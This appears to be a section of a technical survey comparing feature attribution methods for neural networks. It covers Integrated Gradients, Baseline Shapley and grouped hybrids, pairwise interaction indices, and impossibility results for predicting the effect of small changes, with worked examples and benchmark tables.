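Genetics provides a more recent example of how the test can favour similar methods. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse, 2026) explains a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from brain scans and genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network converts each value into a list of numbers. It has no list for half a copy, so Integrated Gradients has to follow a line between the lists instead of between the original values.

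Such a line can still pass through combinations of variants that nobody in the data has. Niwarthana and colleagues replace it with a route from one real person's genotype to another's, through people who differ in as few variants as possible. The shares still add up to the change in output, but the points on the route between one person and the next are still artificial.

They used two tests with opposite biases. When the test preserved realistic combinations of variants, the path through real people scored highest. When it changed variants separately, the new method was competitive with a Shapley method but not clearly better. The new method improved on the straight line in both tests. As in the CERN study, a method's ranking depended on which inputs the test used. The results also suggest that the straight line can score worse than another path for reasons unrelated to Shapley values.

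Other recent benchmarks include both methods but change more than the rule for dividing joint effects. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) uses a deletion test on 500 cases from ten data sets. Kernel SHAP explains the model itself, whereas Integrated Gradients explains a second network trained to imitate it, so any error in the imitation worsens the Integrated Gradients explanation. Kernel SHAP uses only 64 samples per case, even for images of digits with 784 pixels, which is too few to determine 784 shares without further assumptions.

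*AGOP-IxG* (2026) compares Integrated Gradients with a faster approximation of SHAP designed for neural networks, not with Kernel SHAP. The SHAP calculation uses 200 background cases, while Integrated Gradients measures every change from a single baseline, so a difference between their scores could come from the choice of baseline. The paper also converts all shares to absolute values, which removes the distinction between features that raise the output and features that lower it.

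Models built by hand allow a more controlled comparison, because their designers know exactly what each feature does. Lee and colleagues apply Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients to such models, most of them with ten features, and to networks trained on the same data. These tests can show whether a method credits a feature that has no effect, but not which division of a joint effect is correct, because a model's formula doesn't determine one.

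## Image classifiers: methods between the two extremes

For an image classifier, each pixel is a continuous feature, or three in a colour image. Each picture of clothing in Fashion MNIST has 28 × 28 = 784 features. A photograph prepared for a typical network trained on ImageNet has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. Integrated Gradients can handle this many features because one gradient calculation covers them all at once. Baseline Shapley needs a separate model output for each feature in each order. According to Schut and colleagues, the few researchers who had applied it to images used either very small images or very few orders.

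Schut and colleagues propose Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, which switches features in groups rather than one at a time or all together. It includes both rules as special cases.

### Switching features in groups

The method puts the features in a random order and cuts the order into groups of m. Starting at the baseline, it moves the first group along a straight line to its values in the explained input x, while all other features stay fixed. Integrated Gradients divides the resulting change in output among the members of the group. The method then moves the second group in the same way, starting from the point the first move reached, and continues until every feature has its value in x. A feature's share is its average credit over all orders.

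When m = 1, each group contains one feature, which gets the whole change, so the method is Baseline Shapley. When all features are in one group, the order makes no difference and the method is Integrated Gradients.

The weight of a stone block with a square base is x1^2 x2 x3, where x1 is the side, x2 the height and x3 the density. A block with a side of 3 decimetres, a height of 2 decimetres and a density of 2 kilograms per litre weighs 36 kilograms. All three baselines are zero. When features move in groups, one after another, the weight stays at zero until every feature has left its baseline. It therefore rises to 36 kilograms only while the last group is moving, and only the features in that group get credit.

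If m = 2, two features move first and the third moves alone. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 12, as under Baseline Shapley. To get two groups, Schut and colleagues set m to half the number of features, here 1.5, so one feature moves first and the other two follow together. If density moves first, the rest of the route is the earlier box example multiplied by 2, and Integrated Gradients gives 24 to the side and 12 to the height. If height moves first, the side gets 24 and density gets 12. If the side moves first, height and density get 18 each.

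| Grouping | Side | Height | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (Baseline Shapley) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Two together, then one | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| One, then two together | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| All three together (Integrated Gradients) | 18 | 9 | 9 |

Sundararajan and Najmi's construction also leads from one rule to the other, by cutting each feature's change into many small steps. But it multiplies the number of players, whereas grouping reduces that number and therefore the computation.

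Each order gives a continuous route on which no feature reverses direction. Schut and colleagues prove that the method satisfies eight axioms at every group size, including completeness, linearity and the unused-feature rule. Both extremes also satisfy these axioms, so they give no reason to prefer one group size. The intermediate versions can also depend on scale, as Integrated Gradients does. If the model took the area of the block's base as input instead of its side, the shares of 16, 10 and 10 would become 12 each.

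### Why a few groups can be enough

A group of two is most of a three-feature input, but when there are hundreds of features, even a large group contains only a small part of them. If 784 pixels move in eight groups of 98, two particular pixels fall into the same group in only 12 percent of orders. In the other 88 percent, the later pixel gets their whole joint effect, as it would under Baseline Shapley.

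Suppose the volume of the earlier box, x1^2 x2, were one term in a model with 784 features. With eight groups, the side's share of that term would be 9.37, much closer to the 9 that Baseline Shapley gives than to the 12 that Integrated Gradients gives.

This argument is weaker for joint effects that involve many pixels. If 80 pixels form one joint effect, about ten of them are typically in the last group, and Integrated Gradients still divides the credit among those ten. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how many groups a real classifier requires.

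### Sampling the routes

Even 784 features have far too many orders to average over, and each straight segment of a route also requires an integral. The practical version, Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley, draws a random order, picks one random point on each segment, and multiplies each moving feature's slope at that point by the distance the feature travels. It repeats this for many orders and averages the results.

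For the stone block, suppose density changes first, then the side and height change together. The first segment contributes nothing. If the random point on the second segment is its midpoint, the side gets 18 and the height gets 9, a total of 27. If the point is 80 percent of the way along, they get 46.08 and 23.04, a total of 69.12. The average total over all points on the segment is 36.

Schut and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased for any group size. Completeness and symmetry hold only on average, so a finite sample can violate them. Linearity and the unused-feature rule hold in every sample if the user keeps the same random draws when comparing models.

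Each order requires one gradient calculation per group, whereas switching features individually requires one model output per feature, plus one for the baseline. A gradient takes longer to compute than an output, but on large images, using groups requires so many fewer calculations that it is still faster. The table shows the average time for one order on a single graphics card. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, and the vision transformer is a larger network that takes images of 384 × 384 pixels.

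| Procedure | Fashion MNIST network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.33 s | 696 s | 6,064 s |
| 128 groups | 0.40 s | 3.70 s | 4.48 s |
| 8 groups | 0.014 s | 0.23 s | 0.28 s |
| 1 group | 0.002 s | 0.02 s | 0.04 s |

At these speeds, 1,024 orders with eight groups would take about four minutes for one photograph on ResNet50. Switching one feature at a time would take more than eight days for the same number of orders. On the small Fashion MNIST network, using 128 groups was slower than switching all 784 features individually.

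### How close the groups come to Shapley values

To check the approximation, Schut and colleagues estimated the Baseline Shapley values for 40 Fashion MNIST images by averaging over 10,000 orders, changing one feature at a time. A second, independent run gave almost the same values, so the sampling error in these reference values was small. They measured distance from the reference as the sum of squared differences divided by the sum of squared reference values. This distance is 0 for an exact match and 1 for a map that gives every pixel a share of zero.

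With eight or more groups and 10,000 orders, the distance was very close to 0. With one group, where the method is the same as Integrated Gradients, the distance stayed above 1.1. By this measure, Integrated Gradients was further from the Shapley values than a map of zeros, even though both methods divide the same total. So the two methods can disagree far more in a trained image network than the modest differences Feng and colleagues saw in small tabular networks.

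The evidence for the ImageNet networks is less direct, because a converged Shapley reference would have taken too long. Schut and colleagues compared smaller numbers of groups with 128 groups and 10,000 orders. The results stopped changing much at about 16 groups for the vision transformer, but only at about 64 for ResNet50. One or two groups again scored above 1.1. They also used one-at-a-time switching as a reference, with 100 orders on 16 images for ResNet50 and 30 orders on 8 images for the transformer, but these references still had a lot of sampling error. Eight groups may therefore approximate Baseline Shapley less well on ResNet50 than on Fashion MNIST, although the maps look similar.

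### Deletion scores on three networks

Schut and colleagues then compared their method, using eight groups and 1,024 orders, with several others on about 1,000 images per network. Their deletion score is the network's average probability for the class as baseline values replace the pixels in ranked order. A lower score is better, unlike with Hama and colleagues' areas.

Some competing methods modify Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the attributions for 25 copies of the image with random noise added. Guided Integrated Gradients replaces the straight line with a path that moves the features with the smallest slopes at each step. XRAI ranks whole regions of an image instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM, an older method, produces a coarse map from a late layer of a convolutional network.

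| Method | Fashion MNIST network | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| The same with SmoothGrad | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.028 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
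| XRAI | 0.301 | 0.166 | 0.379 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.520 | 0.124 | Not applicable |
| Random order | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

The grouped method had the lowest average score on all three networks, though on the transformer it was only negligibly lower than Guided Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad. Its scores were roughly a quarter of Integrated Gradients' scores on the first two networks and a fifth on the third. In Hama and colleagues' regression tests, by contrast, Integrated Gradients usually scored within 10 percent of Kernel SHAP.

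The grouped method also used much more computation, with 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 gradient calculations per image against 256 for Integrated Gradients. This is unlikely to explain its whole lead, because Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad used 25 × 256 = 6,400 and still scored worse than the grouped method on every network.

SmoothGrad improved Integrated Gradients considerably but made the grouped method slightly worse. Integrated Gradients tends to produce speckled maps, with strong positive and negative shares side by side even where the image is nearly uniform. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging over noisy copies of the image. The grouped method averages over many routes, which may already have a similar effect and would leave SmoothGrad little to improve.

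### When the test uses a different baseline

In this comparison, Integrated Gradients and the grouped method used the same baseline as the deletion test, a uniform image of the average colour in the training data. Schut and colleagues also tried black, white, random noise and a blurred copy of the image. They scored both methods on ResNet50 with every combination of attribution baseline and evaluation baseline. Each cell below gives the Integrated Gradients score first and the Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley score second.

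| Attribution baseline | Tested with black | Tested with white | Tested with average colour | Tested with noise | Tested with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.031 / 0.011 | 0.080 / 0.183 | 0.114 / 0.128 | 0.063 / 0.055 | 0.146 / 0.160 |
| White | 0.089 / 0.172 | 0.028 / 0.011 | 0.103 / 0.097 | 0.056 / 0.027 | 0.131 / 0.120 |
| Average colour | 0.077 / 0.090 | 0.057 / 0.070 | 0.060 / 0.014 | 0.045 / 0.013 | 0.092 / 0.035 |
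| Noise | 0.050 / 0.046 | 0.028 / 0.020 | 0.049 / 0.018 | 0.009 / 0.005 | 0.076 / 0.037 |
| Blur | 0.057 / 0.074 | 0.043 / 0.060 | 0.068 / 0.027 | 0.039 / 0.017 | 0.071 / 0.016 |

For every evaluation baseline, the best score came from the grouped method with the same baseline for attribution. Over the five combinations with matching baselines, the grouped method averaged 0.011 and Integrated Gradients averaged 0.040 (lower is better). Over the other twenty combinations, the averages were 0.072 and 0.073, and Integrated Gradients scored better in eight. The grouped method's large lead in the main experiment therefore depends on matching the baselines.

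When the attribution and test baselines match, the grouped method measures each pixel's effect along routes through the same kind of hybrid inputs as the test uses. Otherwise, it measures the effect of a different change. For example, black pixels get no credit with a black baseline but may matter a great deal when the test turns them white. With a black attribution baseline, the grouped method's score rises from 0.011 on the black test to 0.183 on the white test.

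Testing with a different baseline from the explanation's isn't fairer, since an explanation of how an image differs from a black one needn't predict what happens when its pixels turn white. The matched results support only the claim that the grouped method is better at finding pixels whose replacement with the chosen baseline quickly lowers the probability.

A user who doesn't know which replacement matters might prefer noise as the attribution baseline. With noise, the grouped method averaged 0.030 on the four unmatched tests, lower than with any other baseline, and beat Integrated Gradients on all four.

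The classifier's output doesn't show which baseline is right either. For a photograph of a toucan, all five baselines had a "toucan" probability below 0.5 percent under ResNet50, but their attribution maps differed visibly. No image can be neutral in the sense of having zero probability for every class, because a classifier's probabilities add up to one.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also see no consensus on the best baseline. They show that with a black baseline, the attribution map misses the dark coat of a Doberman and highlights the white background. The maps in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* similarly failed to highlight the black parts of a killer whale. Baseline Shapley would have the same problem with a black baseline.

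Zhuo and Ge build a baseline for each image. They pick a reference image from another class and alter the original in small steps, so that the network's internal representation of it moves towards that of the reference. The altered image becomes the baseline, and the method accumulates slopes along the route formed by the steps. The resulting shares explain why the network predicted one class rather than another. But the baseline and the route depend on the network, so the shares for an average of two networks generally aren't the average of their separate shares.

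### Starting from partial baselines

*Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value* (2023) proposes another way to combine the two rules, called Shapley Integrated Gradients. The method keeps the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients but starts it from a set of hybrid inputs, called partial baselines.

For the box with a side of 3 and a height of 2, only the height changes when the path starts from the partial baseline (3, 0), so the height gets all 18. From (0, 2), the side gets all 18. Averaging the two runs gives each feature 9, the same as under Baseline Shapley.

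With many features, most partial baselines leave a large number to move together, and Integrated Gradients still divides the joint effects among them, so the method imitates only part of the Shapley calculation. It chooses its partial baselines by proportional sampling, which Fanale (2026) describes in *GRALIS* as a way to mirror the distribution of groups in the Shapley value.

Averaging runs from partial baselines can also change the total. For the sum x1 + x2 at (3, 2), the runs from (3, 0) and (0, 2) give the first feature an average of 1.5 and the second an average of 1. The ratio is right, but the total is 2.5 instead of 5, so such shares are more useful for ranking features than for measuring their contributions.

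The evidence for Shapley Integrated Gradients is weaker than the evidence for grouping. Its closest check against Shapley values is a ranking test in GridWorld, a simple simulated environment, whereas Schut and colleagues compared individual shares in a trained image network. On ImageNet, its pixel-removal curves are close to those of ordinary Integrated Gradients with an all-zero or average baseline, while grouping changed the deletion scores several-fold.

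This may be because a run from a partial baseline resembles the second half of a two-group route, with some features already in place and all the others moving together. Schut and colleagues found in tests on ImageNet networks that two groups were still too few to approximate Baseline Shapley. The two papers used different tests, so only a direct comparison could confirm this explanation.

GRALIS, Fanale's own hybrid, shows why it matters that the groups in Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley move one after another. For each feature and each possible group of other features, GRALIS starts again from the baseline and moves the feature and the group together along a straight line. It credits only the one feature, then averages over groups with the Shapley weights. For the stone block, a feature gets credit only when the group contains both of the others, and that group has a weight of one third.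 The shares are therefore a third of those under Integrated Gradients, or 6, 3 and 3 kilograms, which leaves 24 of the 36 kilograms unassigned.

Fanale proves that, for multilinear functions, when all groups carry their ordinary Shapley weights, the total includes only 1/d of a joint effect of d features. In one of Fanale's examples, the shares add up to 8.5 instead of 11. A later version of the calculation could correct for a known shortfall, but the formula doesn't generally cover curved functions such as image classifiers. Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley avoids the shortfall because each group starts where the previous one stopped, so the changes along every route add up to f(x) - f(x').

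## A three-way effect reported as pairs

The methods so far divide every joint effect among individual features, so that each feature gets a single score. An alternative is to score groups of features as well, which leaves some joint effects undivided.

Single-feature shares can hide effects that cancel. Suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. Both switches are down in the baseline and up in the explained input, so the light is off in both cases. Either switch alone would turn it on, so the main effects are 1 and 1 and the joint effect is -2. Baseline Shapley adds half the joint effect to each switch's main effect, so each switch gets 1 - 1 = 0, the same score it would get if neither had moved. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, demonstrate the same problem for Integrated Gradients on a network that computes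 this function. Reporting the main and joint effects separately, as 1, 1 and -2, would show that they cancel.

They also compare two language models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". One rates it positive, and the pair "not" and "bad" has a positive score. The other rates it negative, and pairs such as "movie" and "bad" have negative scores. The pair scores suggest that only the first model has learned how negation works.

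With n features, a full list of groups has 2^n - 1 scores, so these methods set a maximum group size, often two. Ten features then have 55 scores, or 175 if the maximum is three. A joint effect among more features than the maximum has no score of its own, so a rule must still divide it among smaller groups.

The simplest example is the product x1 x2 x3 at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros. The output is 0 unless all three features have switched from 0 to 1, so the whole change of 1 is a three-way joint effect. A method that gives scores only to single features and pairs has to assign this effect to the three pairs, the three single features or both.

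### One third for each pair

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) extends Baseline Shapley's average over orders to groups of features. When the largest groups are pairs, each single feature gets its main effect. For each order, the method scores a pair by switching only the features that come before both members, then measuring the pair's joint effect. The pair's final score is the average over all orders.

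In the example, x1 and x2 have a joint effect of 1 if x3 has already switched and 0 if it hasn't. Since x3 comes before both of them in a third of the orders, the pair gets 1/3. The other two pairs also get 1/3, and the single features get 0.

In general, the Shapley-Taylor index reports effects for groups of features up to a maximum size. It gives a joint effect to its own group if that group is within the maximum. If the group is larger, the index divides the effect equally among the group's subgroups of the maximum size. When the maximum is one feature, this is the equal split of Baseline Shapley.

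An older method, the Shapley interaction index, treats a pair such as x1 and x2 as one player when it orders the features. x3 comes before that pair in half of the orders, so the pair gets 1/2, and so does each of the other two pairs. The single features keep their Shapley values of 1/3, so the scores add up to 2.5 instead of 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this lack of completeness can exaggerate joint effects or give them a sign that seems wrong.

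Their own index is the only one that satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry, a version of the unused-feature rule and an axiom they call interaction distribution. The last axiom requires that a joint effect add nothing to the score of any smaller group below the maximum size. They acknowledge the drawback that scores for groups of the maximum size also include parts of the effects of larger groups. For example, (x1 x2 + x1 x3 + x2 x3) / 3 has three pair effects and x1 x2 x3 has only a three-way effect, but with a maximum size of two the index gives both functions the same scores.

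### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

A feature's Integrated Gradients share is itself a function of the input. Integrated Hessians, a method developed by Janizek and colleagues, applies Integrated Gradients to that function to find how much each feature contributes to the share.

For x1 x2 x3, the share of x1 is x1 x2 x3 / 3. A second application divides this share equally among the three features, so each contributes 1/9 of the product to it. The score for the pair x1 and x2 is what x2 contributes to the share of x1 plus what x1 contributes to the share of x2, or 2/9 of the product. Each single feature's score is what it contributes to its own share, or 1/9. The three pair scores and three single-feature scores add up to the full product.

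The method also divides the joint effect of two features, which it could have assigned entirely to the pair. For x1 x2 at (1, 1), the pair gets 1/2 and each feature gets 1/4 on its own, even though neither feature has a main effect.

In their paper on synergies, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider this a fault. They propose a "baseline test for interactions", which requires a method to assign each joint effect entirely to the group of features that produces it, as long as the group is within the maximum size. Baniecki and colleagues call the problem leakage. In their example, x1 + x1 x2^2 at (3, 2), x1 has a main effect of 3, x2 has none, and their joint effect is 12. Integrated Hessians gives 5.33 to the pair, 4.33 to x1 alone and 5.33 to x2 alone, so x2 scores higher than x1 despite having no main effect.

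They also trained a tiny language model to add and subtract numbers from -9 to 9. Integrated Hessians gave the minus sign a score of its own, although a minus sign should have no effect without the number that follows it.

The criticism is fair if the single-feature scores are meant as main effects, which is how Janizek and colleagues interpret them. But the scores correctly measure how much a feature contributes to its own share. For example, x1's share of the product x1 x2 is x1 x2 / 2, which depends on x1 as much as on x2.

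The weights the two methods use also explain the missing half. On a multilinear function, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians both integrate the pair's weighted mixed second derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. At point t on that line, the Shapley-Taylor weight is 2(1 - t), which integrates to 1, and the Integrated Hessians weight is -2t ln t, which integrates to 1/2. For x1 x2, the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the pair's score is 1 under Shapley-Taylor and 1/2 under Integrated Hessians. For x1 x2 x3, the mixed derivative for x1 and x2 is x3, which equals t on the line, so the scores are 1/3 and 2/9.

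Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this fault with an augmented version of Integrated Hessians. It first calculates main effects and pairwise joint effects from hybrid inputs and assigns each effect to the feature or pair that produces it. It then subtracts these effects from the model and applies Integrated Hessians to the remainder. For x1 x2, nothing remains, and the pair gets the full 1. For x1 x2 x3, there is nothing to subtract, so the scores stay at 2/9 and 1/9. The augmented version still passes the baseline test because the test covers only effects of groups up to the maximum size.

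The fix reduces the speed advantage of Integrated Hessians. Modern software can calculate all of a network's second derivatives in parallel, and Janizek and colleagues found the method slower than others for a few features but more practical for many. They estimated that with 500 features, even a rough calculation of the Shapley interaction index for 1,000 inputs would take 1,000 hours. With the same 500 features, the augmented version needs the model's output at 125,251 points for each input, as well as the derivatives.

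Rectifier networks need another adjustment. A rectifier is made of straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it doesn't exist. For the two salespeople who shared a bonus of max(0, x1 + x2 - 1), the formula would give the pair a score of 0, although their whole bonus of 0.5 was a joint effect. Janizek and colleagues replace rectifiers with softplus, a smooth approximation, without retraining the network. As the approximation improves, the pair's score approaches 0.18. The other 0.32 again leaks into the salespeople's individual scores.

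Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call applying Baseline Shapley twice recursive Shapley. It gives the same scores as Integrated Hessians for x1 x2 and x1 x2 x3, has the same fault, and also has an augmented version. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians as the continuous counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index, but recursive Shapley is a closer match because it agrees with Integrated Hessians on all plain products.

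### What the slopes add

The stone block's weight is x1^2 x2 x3, where x1 is the side of its square base, x2 its height and x3 its density. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, the change is again 1 and comes entirely from a three-way effect. The Shapley-Taylor index uses only hybrid inputs, so it still gives each pair 1/3.

Integrated Hessians divides the output according to the exponents. For a monomial whose exponents add up to M, it gives features i and j together 2 mi mj / M^2 of the output, and feature i alone mi^2 / M^2, where mi is the exponent of feature i. Here M is 4, so side and height together get 1/4, side and density get 1/4, and height and density get 1/8. Side alone gets 1/4, and height alone and density alone get 1/16 each.

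Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose a rule called Sum of Powers, which uses the exponents but gives a large joint effect only to groups of the maximum size. If a monomial has s features, more than the maximum k, a group T of size k gets

[ sum of the exponents in T / M ] × 1 / C(s - 1, k - 1)

of the output. The number C(s - 1, k - 1) counts how many groups of size k contain any given feature, and dividing by it makes the scores add up to the total. For the block, s is 3 and k is 2, so each feature belongs to two pairs. Side and height get (3/4) / 2 = 3/8, as do side and density. Height and density get (2/4) / 2 = 1/4.

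The rule combines the two methods for single features. Integrated Gradients first gives the side half the weight. With the side held at its final value, its share depends on height and density, and the Shapley formula divides that half equally between them, adding 1/4 to each of the side's pairs. The height's share of 1/4 is divided in the same way and adds 1/8 to each of its pairs, so the pair of side and height gets 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8.

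Baniecki and colleagues prove that Sum of Powers always consists of two such parts. Their directional scores report the parts separately. Here, the height contributes 1/4 to the side's share, and the side contributes 1/8 to the height's share.

Like Integrated Gradients, Integrated Hessians and Sum of Powers depend on the scale of the features.

### A best fit with pairs

*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) chooses scores by extending the regression in Kernel SHAP with a term for every pair of features. The scores are the coefficients that best reproduce the model's outputs at hybrid inputs, with an exact match required at the baseline and the explained input.

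For x1 x2 x3, the best fit gives each pair 1/2 and each single feature -1/6. It predicts -1/6 when one feature has switched and 1/6 when two have, while the true output is 0 in both cases. The squared errors at these six inputs add up to 1/6. A fit that used the Shapley-Taylor scores as coefficients would predict 0 for one feature and 1/3 for two, and its squared errors would add up to 1/3.

The negative scores would be misleading if read as effects, since no feature lowers the output. They make sense as corrections in a formula that has no three-way term. Faith-Shap therefore suits someone who wants a simple substitute for the model, while Shapley-Taylor is better for someone who wants each single-feature score to be a main effect.

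Gevaert and Saeys report that Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) showed an equivalence between Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and a third family of scores. This can't mean the scores are always equal, because Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3 of a three-way effect and Faith-Shap gives each pair 1/2. The two methods agree when no joint effect involves more features than the maximum group size, because a formula with terms up to that size can then fit the model perfectly.

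### The largest groups or all subgroups

The table shows how five rules divide the three-way effect x1^2 x2 x3.

| Method | x1 with x2, or x1 with x3 | x2 with x3 | x1 alone | x2 alone, or x3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of Powers | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recursive Shapley | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | 1/2 | -1/6 | -1/6 |

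Shapley-Taylor and Sum of Powers assign an effect that involves many features to the largest groups they score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest such rules for finding strong interactions of a particular size. A biologist looking for pairs of drugs to study together might want a pair to score highly even if its effect also depends on a third drug. These rules give a drug that does nothing by itself an individual score of zero.

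Recursive Shapley and Integrated Hessians spread the effect over all subgroups, including single features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest this approach for emphasizing interactions of every size up to the maximum. The scores measure how much each group takes part in the model's effects, whether or not it could produce any of them alone.

Spreading can leave almost nothing for the pairs when the exponents are very unequal. For x1^100 x2 x3, Integrated Hessians gives 96 percent of the effect to x1 alone, although x1 has no effect without the other two. The augmented version gives the same result, because the effect involves three features. Sum of Powers is much more useful for someone looking for interactions, because it gives 49.5 percent to each pair that contains x1 and 1 percent to the third pair.

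None of these rules can preserve all the information, because three features have seven main and joint effects, and six scores can't represent them all. If the three-way effect matters, the surest solution is to raise the maximum interaction order to three and report that effect directly.

A user can still recover single-feature shares from group scores. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, a feature's own score plus half the score of each pair it belongs to equals its Shapley value. For x1 x2 x3, Shapley-Taylor gives 0 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 and Faith-Shap gives -1/6 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/3. The same sum for Integrated Hessians gives the Integrated Gradients share. For Sum of Powers, the user needs the directional parts, because the two features in a pair may contribute unequal amounts.

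### Tests and later uses

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians on simulated data with ten features, where the correct output was a sum of 20 pair effects. They applied the remove-and-retrain test to pairs instead of single features. They tried five kinds of pair effect, including products and maxima, and report that Integrated Hessians beat four other methods on all of them. However, in the caption to their plotted results, they make an exception for the Shapley interaction index, which was much slower to compute. The data contained no effects of three or more features, so the test couldn't show whether a method divides such effects well.

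Some later work uses pair scores to change the shares of single features. In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) write a feature's Shapley value as its main effect plus a weighted sum of its joint effects with every other feature, measured with different groups of features already present. The weights are half those in the Shapley-Taylor index, so each feature in a pair gets half of the pair's score.

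Chang and colleagues argue that negative joint effects can make important features look unimportant. In one example, the output is the largest of 1, 1, 1 and 4 plus the largest of 6, 6, 6 and 7, with each number supplied by a different feature. The feature that supplies the 7 gets a Shapley value of only 2.5, while the one that supplies the 4 gets 3.25, because three other features supply 6s, which are nearly as large as the 7. Chang and colleagues drop the negative terms, which raises the two shares to 7 and 4. This ranks the features by what each could supply, but the eight shares then add up to 32 for an output of 11. The Shapley values are also reasonable if the question is how much the output would fall without a feature, since removing the 7 lowers it by 1 and removing the 4 lowers it by 3.

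Baniecki and colleagues compared their directional scores with other pair methods on models that match images with text. They put four pictures in a grid and measured the share of each method's total score that linked a word to the correct picture. Random scores would get 0.25. On an older model with four objects to match, three versions of their method scored between 0.84 and 0.90, compared with 0.79 for an existing game-theoretic method and 0.86 for a gradient-based one. On a larger model, their best version tied with the gradient-based method at 0.86. The methods also differ in how they measure the influence of a word or an image patch, so we can't tell from these results which rule for dividing large joint effects works best.

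## Predicting the effect of a small change

Group scores show more about how features act together, but they still describe the whole move from the baseline to the explained input. A rejected loan applicant may instead want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise her score. Income's share can give the wrong answer to that question, even in a model with a single feature.

A feature's share does not reliably show whether a small increase in the feature will raise or lower the output. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x - 2x^2 both go from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the explained input x = 1, so completeness gives the feature a share of 1 in each. Raising x to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 but lowers g to 0.88, because g peaks at x = 0.75 and is already decreasing at x = 1. Similarly, the feature's share for -g is -1, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises the output from -1 to -0.88.

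Baseline Shapley can't distinguish f from g because it evaluates them only at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Integrated Gradients uses the slopes in between, which for g fall from 3 at the baseline to -1 at the explained input. To predict the effect of a small change, the applicant needs only the slope at the explained input, but Integrated Gradients gives the average slope, which is 1.

### Same shares, opposite behaviour

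Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that this problem affects every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity.

The argument extends to several features, for example in models that are a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Both rules give each feature the change in its own term, so as both features go from 0 to 1, the models x1 + x2 and 3x1 - 2x1^2 + x2 have the same shares, 1 and 1. More generally, if a term keeps its values at the baseline and the explained input, bending its curve in between doesn't change the shares, even though the curve can be made to rise, fall or stay flat as it reaches the explained input.

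Suppose a user has a procedure for guessing from the shares whether raising x1 would raise the output. The two models have identical shares, so the procedure gives "yes" with the same probability p for both. It is right with probability p for the first model, where the output rises, and 1 - p for the second, where it falls. These probabilities add up to 1, so any gain in accuracy on one model is an equal loss on the other, and the average accuracy is 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

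The models in this argument have no joint effects, so a different rule for dividing joint effects wouldn't help.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, and Bilodeau and colleagues say neural networks easily meet this requirement. One rectifier is enough here, since 2x - 3 max(0, x - 2/3) goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, where its slope is -1. Linear models and logistic regression are not rich enough. In a logistic regression, if moving a feature away from the baseline has raised the predicted probability, moving it further in the same direction will raise it again. The theorem also requires enough room for the curve to turn between the baseline and the region the user is asking about.

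### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two tasks. The first is recourse, which means finding out how to change a feature to get a better outcome, as the loan applicant wants to do. The second is detecting spurious features, which a model shouldn't rely on, such as a hospital's label on an X-ray. For this task, the user checks whether the output changes at all when the feature changes slightly from its current value.

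A feature's share can overstate or understate the effect of a small change. When x goes from 0 to 1 in the function min(1, 2x), the feature's share is 1, but the function is flat from x = 0.5 onwards, so a small change at x = 1 has no effect. For x^2 - x over the same range, the share is 0, although the slope at x = 1 is 1.

A share can still help show whether the model uses a feature at all between the baseline and the explained input. Both rules assign zero to a feature the model doesn't use, so a non-zero share, if computed exactly, proves that the model uses the feature somewhere in that range. That may be enough for an auditor checking for a forbidden characteristic, but a share of zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

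The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee, not how often it fails. If the outputs of a user's models mostly rise steadily as a feature increases, the user could often rely on the sign of that feature's share to predict whether a small change will raise or lower the output.

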